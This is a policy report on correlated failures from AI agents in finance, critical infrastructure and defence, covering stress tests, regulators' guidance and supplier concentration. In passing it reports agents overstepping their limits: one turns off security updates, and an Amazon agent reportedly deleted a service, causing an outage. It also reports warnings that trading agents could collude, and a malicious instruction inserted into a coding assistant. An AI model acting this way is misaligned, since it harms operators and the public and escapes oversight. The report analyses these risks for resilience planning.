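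Suppose the bank has 5,000 urgent payments to check and 40 trained staff who can each check 15 an hour. In eight hours they can check 4,800, so the bank fails the test with 200 payments unchecked. It could pass by preparing a list of trusted recipients whose payments need no new check, or by training two more people.

How hard the test is to pass depends on those three choices. If the outage lasted two hours, or the tolerance were two days, Bank A would pass easily. A regulator who reports that "all banks passed" without stating those choices tells the public very little.

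A bank can also pass a test in which only it loses its agents, but fail when all banks lose theirs at once. Suppose Bank A has trained its extra staff and can now check every payment by hand. It must pay out £900 million by 5 p.m., but it holds only £300 million in cash and relies on £900 million due from other banks during the day. If only Bank A loses its agents, the money arrives on time and every payment goes out. If all banks lose them, the others might send only half of what they owe before the deadline. Bank A would then have £750 million to spend and would miss £150 million of payments, even though its staff could check them all.

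Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has described how an operational fault can cause a shortage of cash. An outage can block payments or prevent a firm from delivering the collateral (assets pledged as security) that its trading partners require. Customers may then lose confidence and withdraw their money. A test for systemic risk therefore has to stop many banks at the same moment and pass each one's delays on to the others, because adding up separate results from each bank would miss the £150 million.

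### The Bank of England's plans for 2027

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, judges that cyber and operational risks have become a more prominent threat to financial stability. It cites recent advances in AI agents and open-weight models, and incidents that showed how hard it can be to control single agents and groups of them. It also warns that AI is connecting financial firms more closely through shared technologies and providers.

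The Bank also describes a financial connection to AI that could harm a bank even if it uses no agents. Investors are financing data centres through increasingly complex and circular arrangements, so trouble at one AI company could spread through its lenders and shareholders. This risk could combine with the risk of relying on agents, because a developer that lost its funding might have to cut back the service its customers depend on.

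The Bank and the industry have arranged several exercises, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026):

| Date | Exercise | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Industry-wide simulation | Disruption at a global cloud provider |
| December 2026 | Exercise for financial authorities | Simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI |
| 2027 | Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test | Frontier AI disrupts financial services |

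The December exercise tests coordination, such as whether officials know whom to call, agree on what has happened and avoid giving banks conflicting instructions. During the outages of 3 September 2026, for example, authorities would have wanted to know quickly whether three AI services shared a fault. The exercise cannot show whether a bank's staff can still make its payments. That is left to the 2027 test, which will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond and restore services.

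Much of the plan deals with attackers' use of AI. In the British survey, 88% of firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank is also updating CBEST, a programme in which testers imitate real attackers, to reflect what those attackers can now do. Breeden explained in a June speech that this threat comes first because attackers can study a newly released patch to find the flaw it repairs, which makes every bank that is slow to install the patch a target.

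A bank could do well in such a test and still be unable to cope with losing its own agents. An attack usually damages a bank's systems, while the withdrawal of a model leaves them intact but unable to make decisions. The October simulation of a cloud failure was closer to this situation. The 2027 scenario could include it by having the attack force a developer to take its model offline as a precaution, which would stop the agents of banks that were not attacked.

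A model that keeps running but gives wrong answers would be harder still, since banks may take months to notice an error they all share. An ordinary stress test measures time from when the service stops. For this scenario, the Bank would need to measure from the first bad decision and include the time firms take to discover the error.

### Agents that trade or move deposits

An operational stress test would not reveal some risks from agents, because they involve no system failure. The Financial Policy Committee warned in its November assessment that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its user wanted (reported by Business Quarter).

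How much money could leave a bank at once depends partly on how many customers let AI agents manage their savings. International rules require a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of stress. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits and plans for withdrawals of 10%, or £1 billion, over 30 days. If agents manage a fifth of the deposits and move half of that money one morning in response to the same news, £1 billion leaves by midday. The bank can cover this only if it can turn its assets into cash within hours, and it would then have nothing left in reserve for the other 29 days.

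Withdrawals can be very fast without AI, as when customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in 2023. Agents might reduce some panics. An agent that checked the limits of deposit insurance would have little reason to move a fully insured account because of a rumour, whereas the account's owner might move it. But the same agent might move the money every week for a slightly better interest rate, which would make deposits less dependable in normal times.

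Some banks have restricted outside agents' automated access to customers' accounts. This slows withdrawals but makes it harder for customers to use the agent they prefer. The Committee identified unresolved questions about who pays when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Banks will need to record which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Without those records, a supervisor who saw a sudden outflow could not tell whether customers or their agents had caused it.

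Breeden said that in trading, firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She added that the risk of similar agents amplifying a crisis would grow if their objectives drifted from the original ones. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, another member of the Committee, said in November that trading agents could collude and could threaten liquidity, which is traders' willingness to buy when others need to sell.

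International bodies have issued broader warnings. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor and chair of the Financial Stability Board, told the G20 group of large economies in August that the risks from frontier AI "will not respect national borders". In *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (EBA, 2026), the three European agencies named external dependencies and emerging technologies among the main vulnerabilities of the EU's financial system. These warnings are reasons to share information across borders, but neither measures how likely a shared failure is.

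The official judgements rest on very different kinds of support.

| Judgement | Source | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties cause a third of technology failures | EU regulators | Incident reports |
| Four cloud companies could disrupt many firms at once | British Treasury | Evidence from suppliers and regulators |
| Agents have a limited role in systemically important functions | Financial Policy Committee | Consistent with survey answers |
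| Disruption at many firms at once deserves a higher likelihood | Breeden | Tests of AI hacking skills, plus judgement |
| Agents could speed up withdrawals | Financial Policy Committee | A scenario |
| Trading agents could amplify a crisis | Breeden and Hall | Scenarios, with simulations under way |

The first three describe the present, while the last three describe a possible future. The last three may still be right, since nobody can collect data on mass withdrawals by agents until agents control many deposits, but a supervisor should treat them as reasons to test rather than as forecasts.

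The Bank is trying to replace some of the scenarios with experiments. In Project Logos, it works with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank to learn which features of an AI agent's design cause herding. The agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. Hansen and Lee's experiment suggests that instructions should be a priority for testing, since guidance on maximising profit was enough to make their agents herd. The project would be most useful if it tested the instructions that real firms use, though they may be reluctant to share them.

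### Circuit breakers and kill switches

Breeden suggested that markets may need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. In September, Bailey also called for an AI kill switch, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, which pause all trading for a few minutes or longer when prices fall by a set amount, so that people can check what has happened and find buyers. The exchange does not need to know who is selling or why. A kill switch aimed at AI would have to be more selective, so somebody would first need to identify which orders came from agents, and perhaps from which model.

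A pause does least harm when the activity can wait. Most share trades can, but a trading agent may also be protecting its owner against losses, and switching it off leaves the owner exposed. A bank's payment checks can wait even less. If an authority shut down a faulty model that 50 banks used for those checks, the shutdown would be a correlated failure, as the American order against Fable 5 was.

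Milder limits may be safer. A cap on agents' trading worked well in Kohli's simulated market. For payments, an authority might lower the amount that agents can send without approval, for example from £50,000 to £5,000, and let routine transfers continue. Staff would then have to approve larger transfers, so the limit would work only in banks that still had enough staff to do this. A stress test could measure whether banks have enough staff by applying the limit to all of them on the same afternoon.

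Breeden also suggested that agents' objectives might include public policy goals. An agent could, for instance, sell more slowly when a market is already falling. But its owner would lose money whenever other agents sold first, so such a rule would probably have to apply to everyone.

### What one firm's assessment misses

Dubai's financial regulator has proposed four questions about AI agents' speed, reach, authority and trust. A bank can answer them for its own agents, but the answers do not amount to an assessment of the whole system.

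| Question | What one bank can check | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How quickly its agent can move money | Whether agents at other banks will move at the same moment |
| Reach | Which accounts and systems its agent can use | How many other banks' agents rely on the same model |
| Authority | How much its agent may spend without approval | The total that all agents may spend within their separate limits |
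| Trust | How carefully its staff check the agent's work | Whether other firms' agents accept that work without checking it |

The difference is clearest in the authority firms give their agents. Suppose 50 investment firms each allow an agent to sell £20 million of government bonds a day without approval. Each firm may regard this as a small, well-controlled amount. Together, the agents could sell £1 billion in one day without any manager's approval, and they would be most likely to do so in response to the same news. A risk officer at one of the firms could review its limit every week and find no reason to change it.

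The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, including management oversight, testing and incident management, should reduce the number of faulty agents. But they are mainly for individual institutions, and 50 well-run firms could still reach the same £1 billion.

### Whether existing rules are enough

British authorities have mostly applied existing rules to AI. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA are consulting until 26 February 2027 on guidance on cyber security and resilience that explains how current requirements apply and adds no new ones. The case for this approach is that a well-written rule does not depend on the technology, while rules written for the agents of 2026 might be out of date by 2028. For example, a bank that must make its urgent payments by the end of the day has to prepare for the loss of an AI model just as it prepares for a flood.

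This argument is strong for outages. The law already lets the Treasury designate an AI developer and sets no limit on how many suppliers it can designate, and the Bank can include the withdrawal of a model in a stress test. The remaining step is to use these powers. If banks had to pass the test with their agents switched off, they would have to keep enough trained staff, even if no rule mentioned AI.

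Existing financial rules work less well for AI agents where they rely on assumptions about people. Breeden said that Britain's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". A rule that makes a senior manager responsible for a decision works best when the manager can follow what the agent did, which is harder if the agent made 10,000 decisions that day. A liquidity rule built around a 30-day crisis depends on withdrawals taking time. Regulators could keep both rules and change the details, for example by requiring banks to show how much cash they could raise in three hours.

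Regulators may need to set new requirements for recovery. Breeden asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as banks in Ukraine have prepared to do since 2022. She also asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems from bare machines. These measures would be expensive, and a bank has little reason to pay for them on its own because much of the benefit goes to other banks and their customers.

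Backup arrangements between banks would also need careful design. If Bank B stands ready to make Bank A's payments but checks them with the same model Bank A uses, it cannot help when that model fails. Before relying on such an arrangement, a regulator could switch off each shared layer in turn, including the login service, and see whether Bank B can still pay Bank A's customers.

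## How infrastructure and cyber security agencies assess AI agents

Financial regulators can make banks rehearse the loss of a shared supplier. The agencies that protect power, water, hospitals and computer networks rely more on written advice, risk assessments and legal lists of important sectors or suppliers. These methods differ in how much of the system they cover.

| Method | Who carries it out | What it examines | Scope |
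|---|---|---|---|
| Security guidance | Cyber security agencies write it, and organisations apply it | An organisation's own agents and suppliers | One organisation |
| Sector risk assessment | Lead government agencies | How a sector uses AI and what could go wrong | One sector |
| Audit | A legislature's auditors | Whether agencies assessed the risks properly | The assessments themselves |
| Infrastructure designation | Governments | Whether a sector or supplier needs special protection | One sector or supplier |
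| Model classification | The European Commission | A model's abilities and reach | One model across the EU |
| Coordinated supply chain assessment | EU governments together | The suppliers behind one technology | Many sectors and countries |
| Risk register | National governments | How likely and how harmful a scenario is | A whole country |

### Advice for organisations that use agents

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published in May 2026 sorts the risks of agents into five categories.

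| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task requires | A calendar agent can read everyone's meetings, not only its user's |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure | Software checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, so the agent keeps access it should have lost |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
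| Structural | Links between agents and tools let a fault spread | An agent picks a malicious tool whose name resembles a legitimate one |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why an agent acted | Several agents approve a wrong payment, and their separate logs do not show which one caused the error |

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to extend an agent's access in stages as evidence about its behaviour accumulates. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Organisations should also keep a register of approved agents, refuse access to any agent not on it, and be able to restore an earlier working version.

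At wholesaler A, the forecasting agent could probably run under these rules, but a person would have to approve the buying agent's large payments. The advice is voluntary. The agencies say agents already support critical work, so some organisations have evidently gone further than the agencies recommend.

The agencies suggest having agents check each other's outputs, and requiring several agents to agree before any of them takes a moderately risky action. Such checks add little if the agents share a model and, judging by Kohli's test of nine models, perhaps not much more if they use different ones.

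The agencies admit that current security tests for agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They therefore recommend a method from safety engineering called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. An analyst starts with an unacceptable loss, such as a ward running out of infusion sets, and maps who or what controls each step that could lead to it. For each control, the analyst asks how taking an action, not taking it, or taking it at the wrong time could contribute to the loss. The sanctions-checking agent, for example, could block a lawful manufacturer or clear it a week too late. This method can uncover failures that occur even when every component works as designed.

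To draw such a map for all of a country's hospital wholesalers, an analyst would need to know every firm's suppliers, and the guidance does not ask anyone to collect that information. It treats outside components as a danger to the organisation that installs them, and tells that organisation to verify them and obtain a software bill of materials, a list of the software's parts. Nine wholesalers could each verify the same model, enter it in their own registers and still all stop work in the same outage.

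### AI in industrial control systems

A failure in a pump or a generator can injure people, so security agencies have written separate advice for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries contributed to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by CISA, the American agency for cyber and infrastructure security.

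In industrial companies, models that make predictions from sensor data usually run close to the machines, while language models usually stay in the business network, where they might help schedule repairs. The agencies want to keep this arrangement, and wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

The dangers the agencies list include models that become less accurate when a factory changes its process, and false alarms that distract operators. Operators may also forget how to run equipment by hand. To prevent this, the agencies recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses. They also say that any process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

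The agencies also prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI system but does not give that system permanent access to the network. With this design, if a water company's AI supplier goes offline, the company loses its forecasts but its pumps keep running.

CISA and its partners tell operators to put detailed questions to their equipment suppliers:

- Where does the model run, and what other software does the product contain?
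- Can the product work without a constant internet connection?
- Can the operator turn the AI features off?
- Will the supplier warn customers if it finds that the AI can give bad advice?

Wholesaler B would have discovered its dependence on Cloud One by asking the first of these questions. But the answers go only to the company that asks. If 200 water companies asked one pump maker where its model runs, each might learn that it runs on Cloud One without learning that the other 199 got the same answer. A government agency could find this shared dependence by collecting the replies.

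The guidance also warns that a foreign supplier may have to obey orders from its own government that conflict with its customers' interests. Six months later, the American order on Anthropic's models showed that this could happen suddenly.

A worked example in the guidance shows how an assessment of one company can easily miss a shared risk. A fictional operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the operator names is that staff might replace parts too early. But if 40 power stations used the same model and it missed a certain kind of worn bearing, several could lose generators in the same month, even if each station's own assessment was reasonable.

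### American risk assessments by sector

The United States divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, from dams to finance, and assigns each at least one lead federal agency. In October 2023 President Biden ordered these agencies to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and every year after that. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for election infrastructure.

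CISA gave them a template with three kinds of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install AI. The sudden loss of Anthropic's models in June 2026 would not have fitted easily into any of these categories, since it was neither an attack nor a malfunction.

For its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, checked whether the agencies had completed six basic tasks.

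| Task | Assessments that completed it fully, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 |
| Identify the risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 |
| Measure the level of each risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 |

Only one assessment covered likelihood, which an agency needs to decide sensibly what to fix first. Suppose one failure would cost a sector $50 million and has a 20% chance of happening in a year, while another would cost $1 billion and has a 0.1% chance. The expected annual losses are $10 million and $1 million, but an agency that looked only at impact would start with the billion-dollar failure. That might still be right if the sector could not recover from such a loss, but the agency should make that choice knowingly.

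The agencies had some excuse, because they had only 90 days and CISA's original guidance did not fully cover the tasks that GAO later checked. There was also very little data on AI failures, so any single percentage would have been partly a guess. Giving a range and explaining it would have been more honest and still useful.

Even 16 perfect sector assessments could leave a systemic risk undetected, because they would look the same whether the sectors fail separately or together. As with the 100 firms, a 1% chance of failure in each sector could mean scattered outages or, if the sectors share a supplier, a single outage that stops all 16.

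Somebody therefore has to compare suppliers across sectors. Biden's order told the agencies to work with CISA on cross-sector risks, but none of GAO's six tasks involved checking whether the agencies had identified shared suppliers.

### What has changed since the audit

CISA issued a better template in August 2024, before GAO published its findings, but the new template still did not fully cover likelihood. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, agreed to close the remaining gaps. President Trump then revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the month the second round of assessments was due.

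The department later told GAO that a wider review of infrastructure policy had paused the work. As of February 2026, the department expected to finish by 31 March 2027, more than two years after the audit. By comparison, Fable 5 was released, withdrawn and made available again in less than a month.

The government also weakened a channel through which it might have learned about shared suppliers. In 2025 it abolished the legal framework that let companies discuss infrastructure risks with officials in confidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Confidentiality matters because a list of which power companies depend on which model would help an attacker choose a target. The Department of Homeland Security proposed a replacement in July 2026, as Geller (2026) reported in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*.

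CISA promises guidance based on data about companies' dependence on third parties in its new strategic plan, which mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* by Geller (2026). The agency is also rebuilding after staff cuts and will spend a year reviewing its capabilities, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. The third-party data could supply what the sector assessments lacked if CISA records the model and cloud behind each product as well as the company that sold it.

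### Predictable fallbacks and certification

GAO followed up in November 2026 with a broader study of AI in cyber security. It consulted experts from government, industry and universities, then set out 16 options for policymakers without recommending any of them. Several of the options concern what happens when security teams depend on AI.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a deterministic fallback as one option for critical security work. A deterministic system follows strict rules and has predictable outputs, whereas a language model may respond differently to the same input. The fallback, which GAO defines to include manual procedures, would take over if the AI system became unavailable, failed, or produced results inconsistent with its purpose.

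The last of these conditions is the hardest to detect, because an agent that wrongly closes alerts about real attacks still appears to be working. A security team could test for this by adding ten known attack alerts to the agent's queue every day and switching to the fallback if the agent missed two or more. An agent that normally misses 3% of attacks, as the best arrangement in the trial by Tsegai and colleagues did, would fail this test by chance about once a month. If a faulty model update raised the share to 40%, the test would have a 95% chance of catching the problem on the first day.

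Predictable software can still fail in many places at once, as the CrowdStrike update did. If most hospitals bought their fallback rules from one security company, they would have replaced one shared dependency with another.

A stricter option is to keep autonomous, unpredictable AI out of consequential functions until someone has certified it. Suppliers would then bear the burden of proof before an accident rather than after one. A certifier would also see many customers' plans, and could notice if most of them relied on one model.

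But it is unclear what a certifier would test. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defence. A certificate might also go out of date as soon as a developer changed the model, and the restored Fable 5 already differed from the original. If only two models passed, certification would increase concentration.

Attackers would use uncertified AI agents. According to GAO, an investigation found in June 2026 that an attacker had used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products.

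Certifying actions instead of models would be a workable compromise. Uncertified agents could search for software flaws and sort alerts, but a person would have to approve any step that disconnected a machine or blocked a supplier. GAO lists human approval of consequential actions as a separate option. It also suggests maintaining workers' existing security skills, without which neither human approval nor a manual fallback would be much use.

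### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called on the president to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* uses four criteria that CISA proposed in 2021 for judging new sectors. The table compares ARI's case with the main objections.

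| Criterion | Case for designating AI | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| The sector provides common functions | Developers, data centres, chipmakers and delivery platforms together supply AI to the whole economy | Many of these companies already fit into existing sectors |
| Disruption would be debilitating | Government, defence, finance and energy use AI, and a few developers supply the main models | AI outages so far have been disruptive but not debilitating |
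| Existing arrangements do not manage the risks | No authority covers threats such as poisoned training data and stolen models on the scale required | Existing agencies could improve their assessments without a new sector |
| Coordination would help | A lead agency could set standards, collect incident reports and share intelligence | The government has recently cut back its coordination, and a new label would not restore it |

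The second criterion matters most. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees said they used AI at least several times a week. The survey shows how common AI use is, but not what would stop without it.

ARI has better evidence from a near miss in July 2025. An attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant whose extension had 964,000 installations. The instructions reached the official product and failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. Without that error, a single compromised product might have damaged software at many organisations at once.

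Data centres face physical risks too. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. ARI also points out that the large transformers serving data centres can take months or years to replace, and that fibre cables often run beside power lines, so one storm can cut both. A cluster of data centres can in turn destabilise a whole region's power supply if it disconnects itself during a grid disturbance, because demand drops suddenly.

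An assessment of the energy sector alone, or of AI alone, could easily miss that loop. This is a good reason to look across sectors, but less clearly a reason to add another sector.

CISA once suggested space systems and the bioeconomy as possible new sectors, but the White House added neither when it revised the framework in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. ARI responds to this precedent by arguing that AI has distinctive risks and that space already had regulators. This answers the objection to the bioeconomy better than the objection to space, because AI is at least as much a part of other sectors as satellites are. Information technology is also already one of the 16 sectors that GAO lists.

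Choosing a lead agency could be difficult. ARI wants CISA to lead, as Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. But the Commerce and Treasury departments already play large roles in AI policy, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Designating AI as critical infrastructure might help companies get permits and finance for new data centres. The extra capacity would make shortages less likely, but it could deepen dependence on the companies that own it.

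A narrower proposal in the same report seems more useful. ARI wants the government to identify the AI companies whose failure would do the most widespread damage, and to give them priority for protection and standards. Officials could compare the sectors' dependencies to produce a list of particular suppliers, like the British Treasury's list for finance. If the government created a new sector covering everything from chip factories to chatbots, officials would still have to identify those suppliers.

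### Britain's proposed powers over AI developers

In October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would apply to AI developers anywhere in the world. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, the clause would let the government inspect developers, test their products and require them to test their models, with penalties for those that refused.

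Whether the powers applied to a developer would depend on who used its model. A developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model, even if they used it only through a product built on its open weights. This would fill a gap in the financial regime, which had not designated any specialist AI developer by November, and extend oversight to functions outside finance.

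Smith objects that the government introduced the clause late, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. The piece also warns that Britain depends on foreign models and may get them later if regulation becomes more burdensome. It cites research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The figures predate the clause, so they don't measure how inspections would affect releases.

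If a developer withdrew from Britain to avoid inspection, all its British customers would lose access to its models at once, which is the kind of correlated failure that inspections are meant to prevent. The government could reduce this risk by inspecting only models that essential services depend on, and by giving customers time to switch before it imposes a penalty that might end the service.

If the model is open-weight, its developer may have no contract with the energy company and no way to change the copies the company has downloaded. Penalising the developer could influence the next version but would not fix the one already in use.

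Testing a developer's model also would not show whether its customers could manage without it. To find that out, inspectors would have to visit, for example, a power company that uses the model and ask whether it had kept enough engineers to run the grid by hand.

### European tests of reach and supply chains

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". In the Act, unlike in this report, the term means risks from a model's most powerful capabilities that could affect the EU market or the public on a large scale, whether or not several organisations fail together.

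A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It also qualifies if the European Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission considers the model's size, training data and test results, and how many people and businesses use it. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

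Reach is therefore one of several criteria, and passing 10,000 registered business users does not automatically classify a model. The count is also a crude measure because it does not reflect how much users depend on the model. A model that 12,000 florists use to write advertisements would pass the threshold. A model inside one procurement application might have a single registered business user, the application's maker, even if 300 hospital wholesalers would stop ordering without it.

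Developers of models in this category must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. These duties may prevent some shared failures, but they do not require a hospital or a power company to have a fallback.

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on the cyber security of essential services, comes closer to examining a whole system. It covers 18 sectors, including energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure. It allows EU governments to assess the supply chain of a critical technology together with the Commission and the EU's cyber security agency. They can consider how heavily essential services rely on the technology and whether alternatives exist, as well as non-technical risks such as foreign government influence over a supplier.

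EU governments used a similar joint approach to study 5G mobile networks in 2019, and agreed the following year on measures that included restrictions on high-risk suppliers. An assessment of AI agents could ask hospitals, railways and power companies what they depend on at each layer, from orchestration software down to chips, and compare their answers. It might find that all three use the same cloud through different applications.

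One weakness of a joint assessment is that organisations covered by the directive only have to take the results into account when they manage their suppliers, which could mean anything from changing cloud providers to adding a paragraph to a risk report. The assessment also takes a long time, so its findings could describe last year's models. Clouds and chips change more slowly than models, so an assessment of them would stay useful for longer than a ranking of model developers.

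### Risk registers and national dependence

A national risk register covers the widest range of emergencies but usually gives the least detail about each. Britain's National Risk Register rates the likelihood and impact of a reasonable worst-case scenario for events such as a pandemic or a national power cut. The 2023 edition classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge, and did not rate it alongside those events.

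That was sensible for broad concerns such as misinformation, which have no start date. But officials can describe the loss of a widely used model as an event. They could estimate, for example, how many operations hospitals would postpone if the model used for half the country's hospital ordering became unavailable for a week.

The likelihood would be much harder to estimate. Britain's register groups accidents into broad bands by their likelihood over five years. The top band is above 25% and the next is 5% to 25%. In the earlier example of 100 firms, total failure has about a 17% chance over five years if the two suppliers use separate clouds. A shared cloud would move the scenario into the top band, so a single hidden dependency could change the official rating.

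Australian law addresses dependence more directly. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, a minister can declare an asset a system of national significance, taking into account the consequences of its failure and its links with other critical infrastructure. The government can then require the owner to prepare for cyber incidents, run exercises and look for vulnerabilities.

The Act covers data storage and processing, so it could apply to a data centre that runs agents for hospitals and power companies. It is less clear whether it would apply to a foreign developer whose model runs there. Declarations are private, which keeps a list of targets from attackers but also means customers don't know that the government considers their supplier so important.

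### Whether to act before adoption goes further

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with. They propose remedies based on earlier experience of bringing new technology into critical systems, and want these in place before changing course becomes too difficult or expensive.

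Current practice does not match that urgency. Agencies have published detailed advice, but organisations do not have to follow it, and the American government does not expect to finish correcting a 2023 template until 2027. A utility that signs a five-year AI contract this winter will have made its most important decisions before the corrected template is ready.

Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers, leaving fewer people who can step in when it fails. This makes delay more harmful each year. But governments could also act too early, before they know what to require. GAO's findings suggest that a certification rule written today might measure the wrong things, and such a rule could lock utilities into whichever models happened to pass.

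The study contrasts a bank, where a faulty model might produce an unnecessary fraud alert, with a utility, where it might cut off power or water. This comparison is fair for a single mistake, but it understates the harm that could result if many banks made the same mistake at once and stopped honest companies from paying for medical supplies.

Some precautions do not depend on better tests of AI. A water company with 12 operators who can run its plant by hand could give each of them one manual shift every three months, for a total of 48 shifts a year. If it lets those operators leave, it may need years to train replacements, and it would have to find someone who still knew enough to teach them. A government could find out how many water companies are in that position by asking each one for the date of its last manual shift.

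## How defence bodies assess dependence on AI agents and their suppliers

Infrastructure agencies mostly advise other organisations about AI agents, but defence ministries must also assess agents that their own staff use and build. The best-documented example is the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its dispute with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, reached the courts in 2026 and made some of the department's internal reasoning public.

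### Agents at the Pentagon

In March 2026 the Pentagon gave its 3 million personnel a tool for building their own agents, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. The tool is part of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and uses Google's Gemini models. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the tool builds an agent to do it.

Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, according to an unnamed Pentagon official cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports or estimates of what an operation would need, while others describe images or analyse financial data. These particular agents have much less authority than wholesaler A's buying agent, because they produce drafts and analysis rather than committing the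 Pentagon to anything.

The official gave figures for sessions, each being one person's use of one agent, but not for how many agents were in regular use. In mid-April there were about 180,000 sessions a week, or fewer than two per agent. A popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, so most of the others probably sat idle. The average since launch was about 220,000 a week, from a total of 1.1 million, so use may already have fallen after an initial rush.

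The most widely used agents pose the greatest risk of correlated failure. Staff can share an agent with their whole team, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has started releasing agents centrally (DefenseScoop, 2026). If a widely shared agent contained an outdated rule about medical supplies, many units could repeat the mistake in their plans.

All the agents built with Google's tool also depended on Google's models. Around the end of August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, according to Fortune (2026). Staff can now use another chatbot if Gemini fails, but an agent built with Google's tool might not work with another company's model.

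Pentagon officials argue that moving slowly is also dangerous, because adversaries could get ahead. Critics quoted by Breaking Defense point to an Amazon agent that reportedly deleted a software service to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, co-signed the May guidance that advises using agents only for low-risk tasks. Using agents to draft reports fits that advice if people check the drafts.

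Those people are also the fallback, and there are now fewer of them. Glassman, a Pentagon official, told a conference in April that the department had "lost some really, really good people" through a resignation programme, and presented AI as part of the response.

### Eight companies on classified networks

The Pentagon has also made agreements to put advanced AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026), from the news aggregator AI Brief, lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

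The eight suppliers work at different layers, so they are not all alternatives to one another. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Reflection develop models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are major cloud providers and Nvidia designs chips. An agent that used an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud would depend on at least two of the eight.

To have a real alternative, a planner would need a second model on a second cloud and would have to test the agent on both. The list of companies does not show whether any unit has done this.

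### What each assessment would reveal

Defence bodies use several kinds of assessment before and after they adopt a system. Most are designed to assess one system or supplier at a time.

| Assessment | What officials check | Would it reveal that many units share a point of failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation to operate | Whether a system is secure enough to use | Only if they also record which units use it and what lies beneath it |
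| Test and evaluation | Whether a model or workflow performs well enough | It could reveal a shared flaw, but not how many units it would affect |
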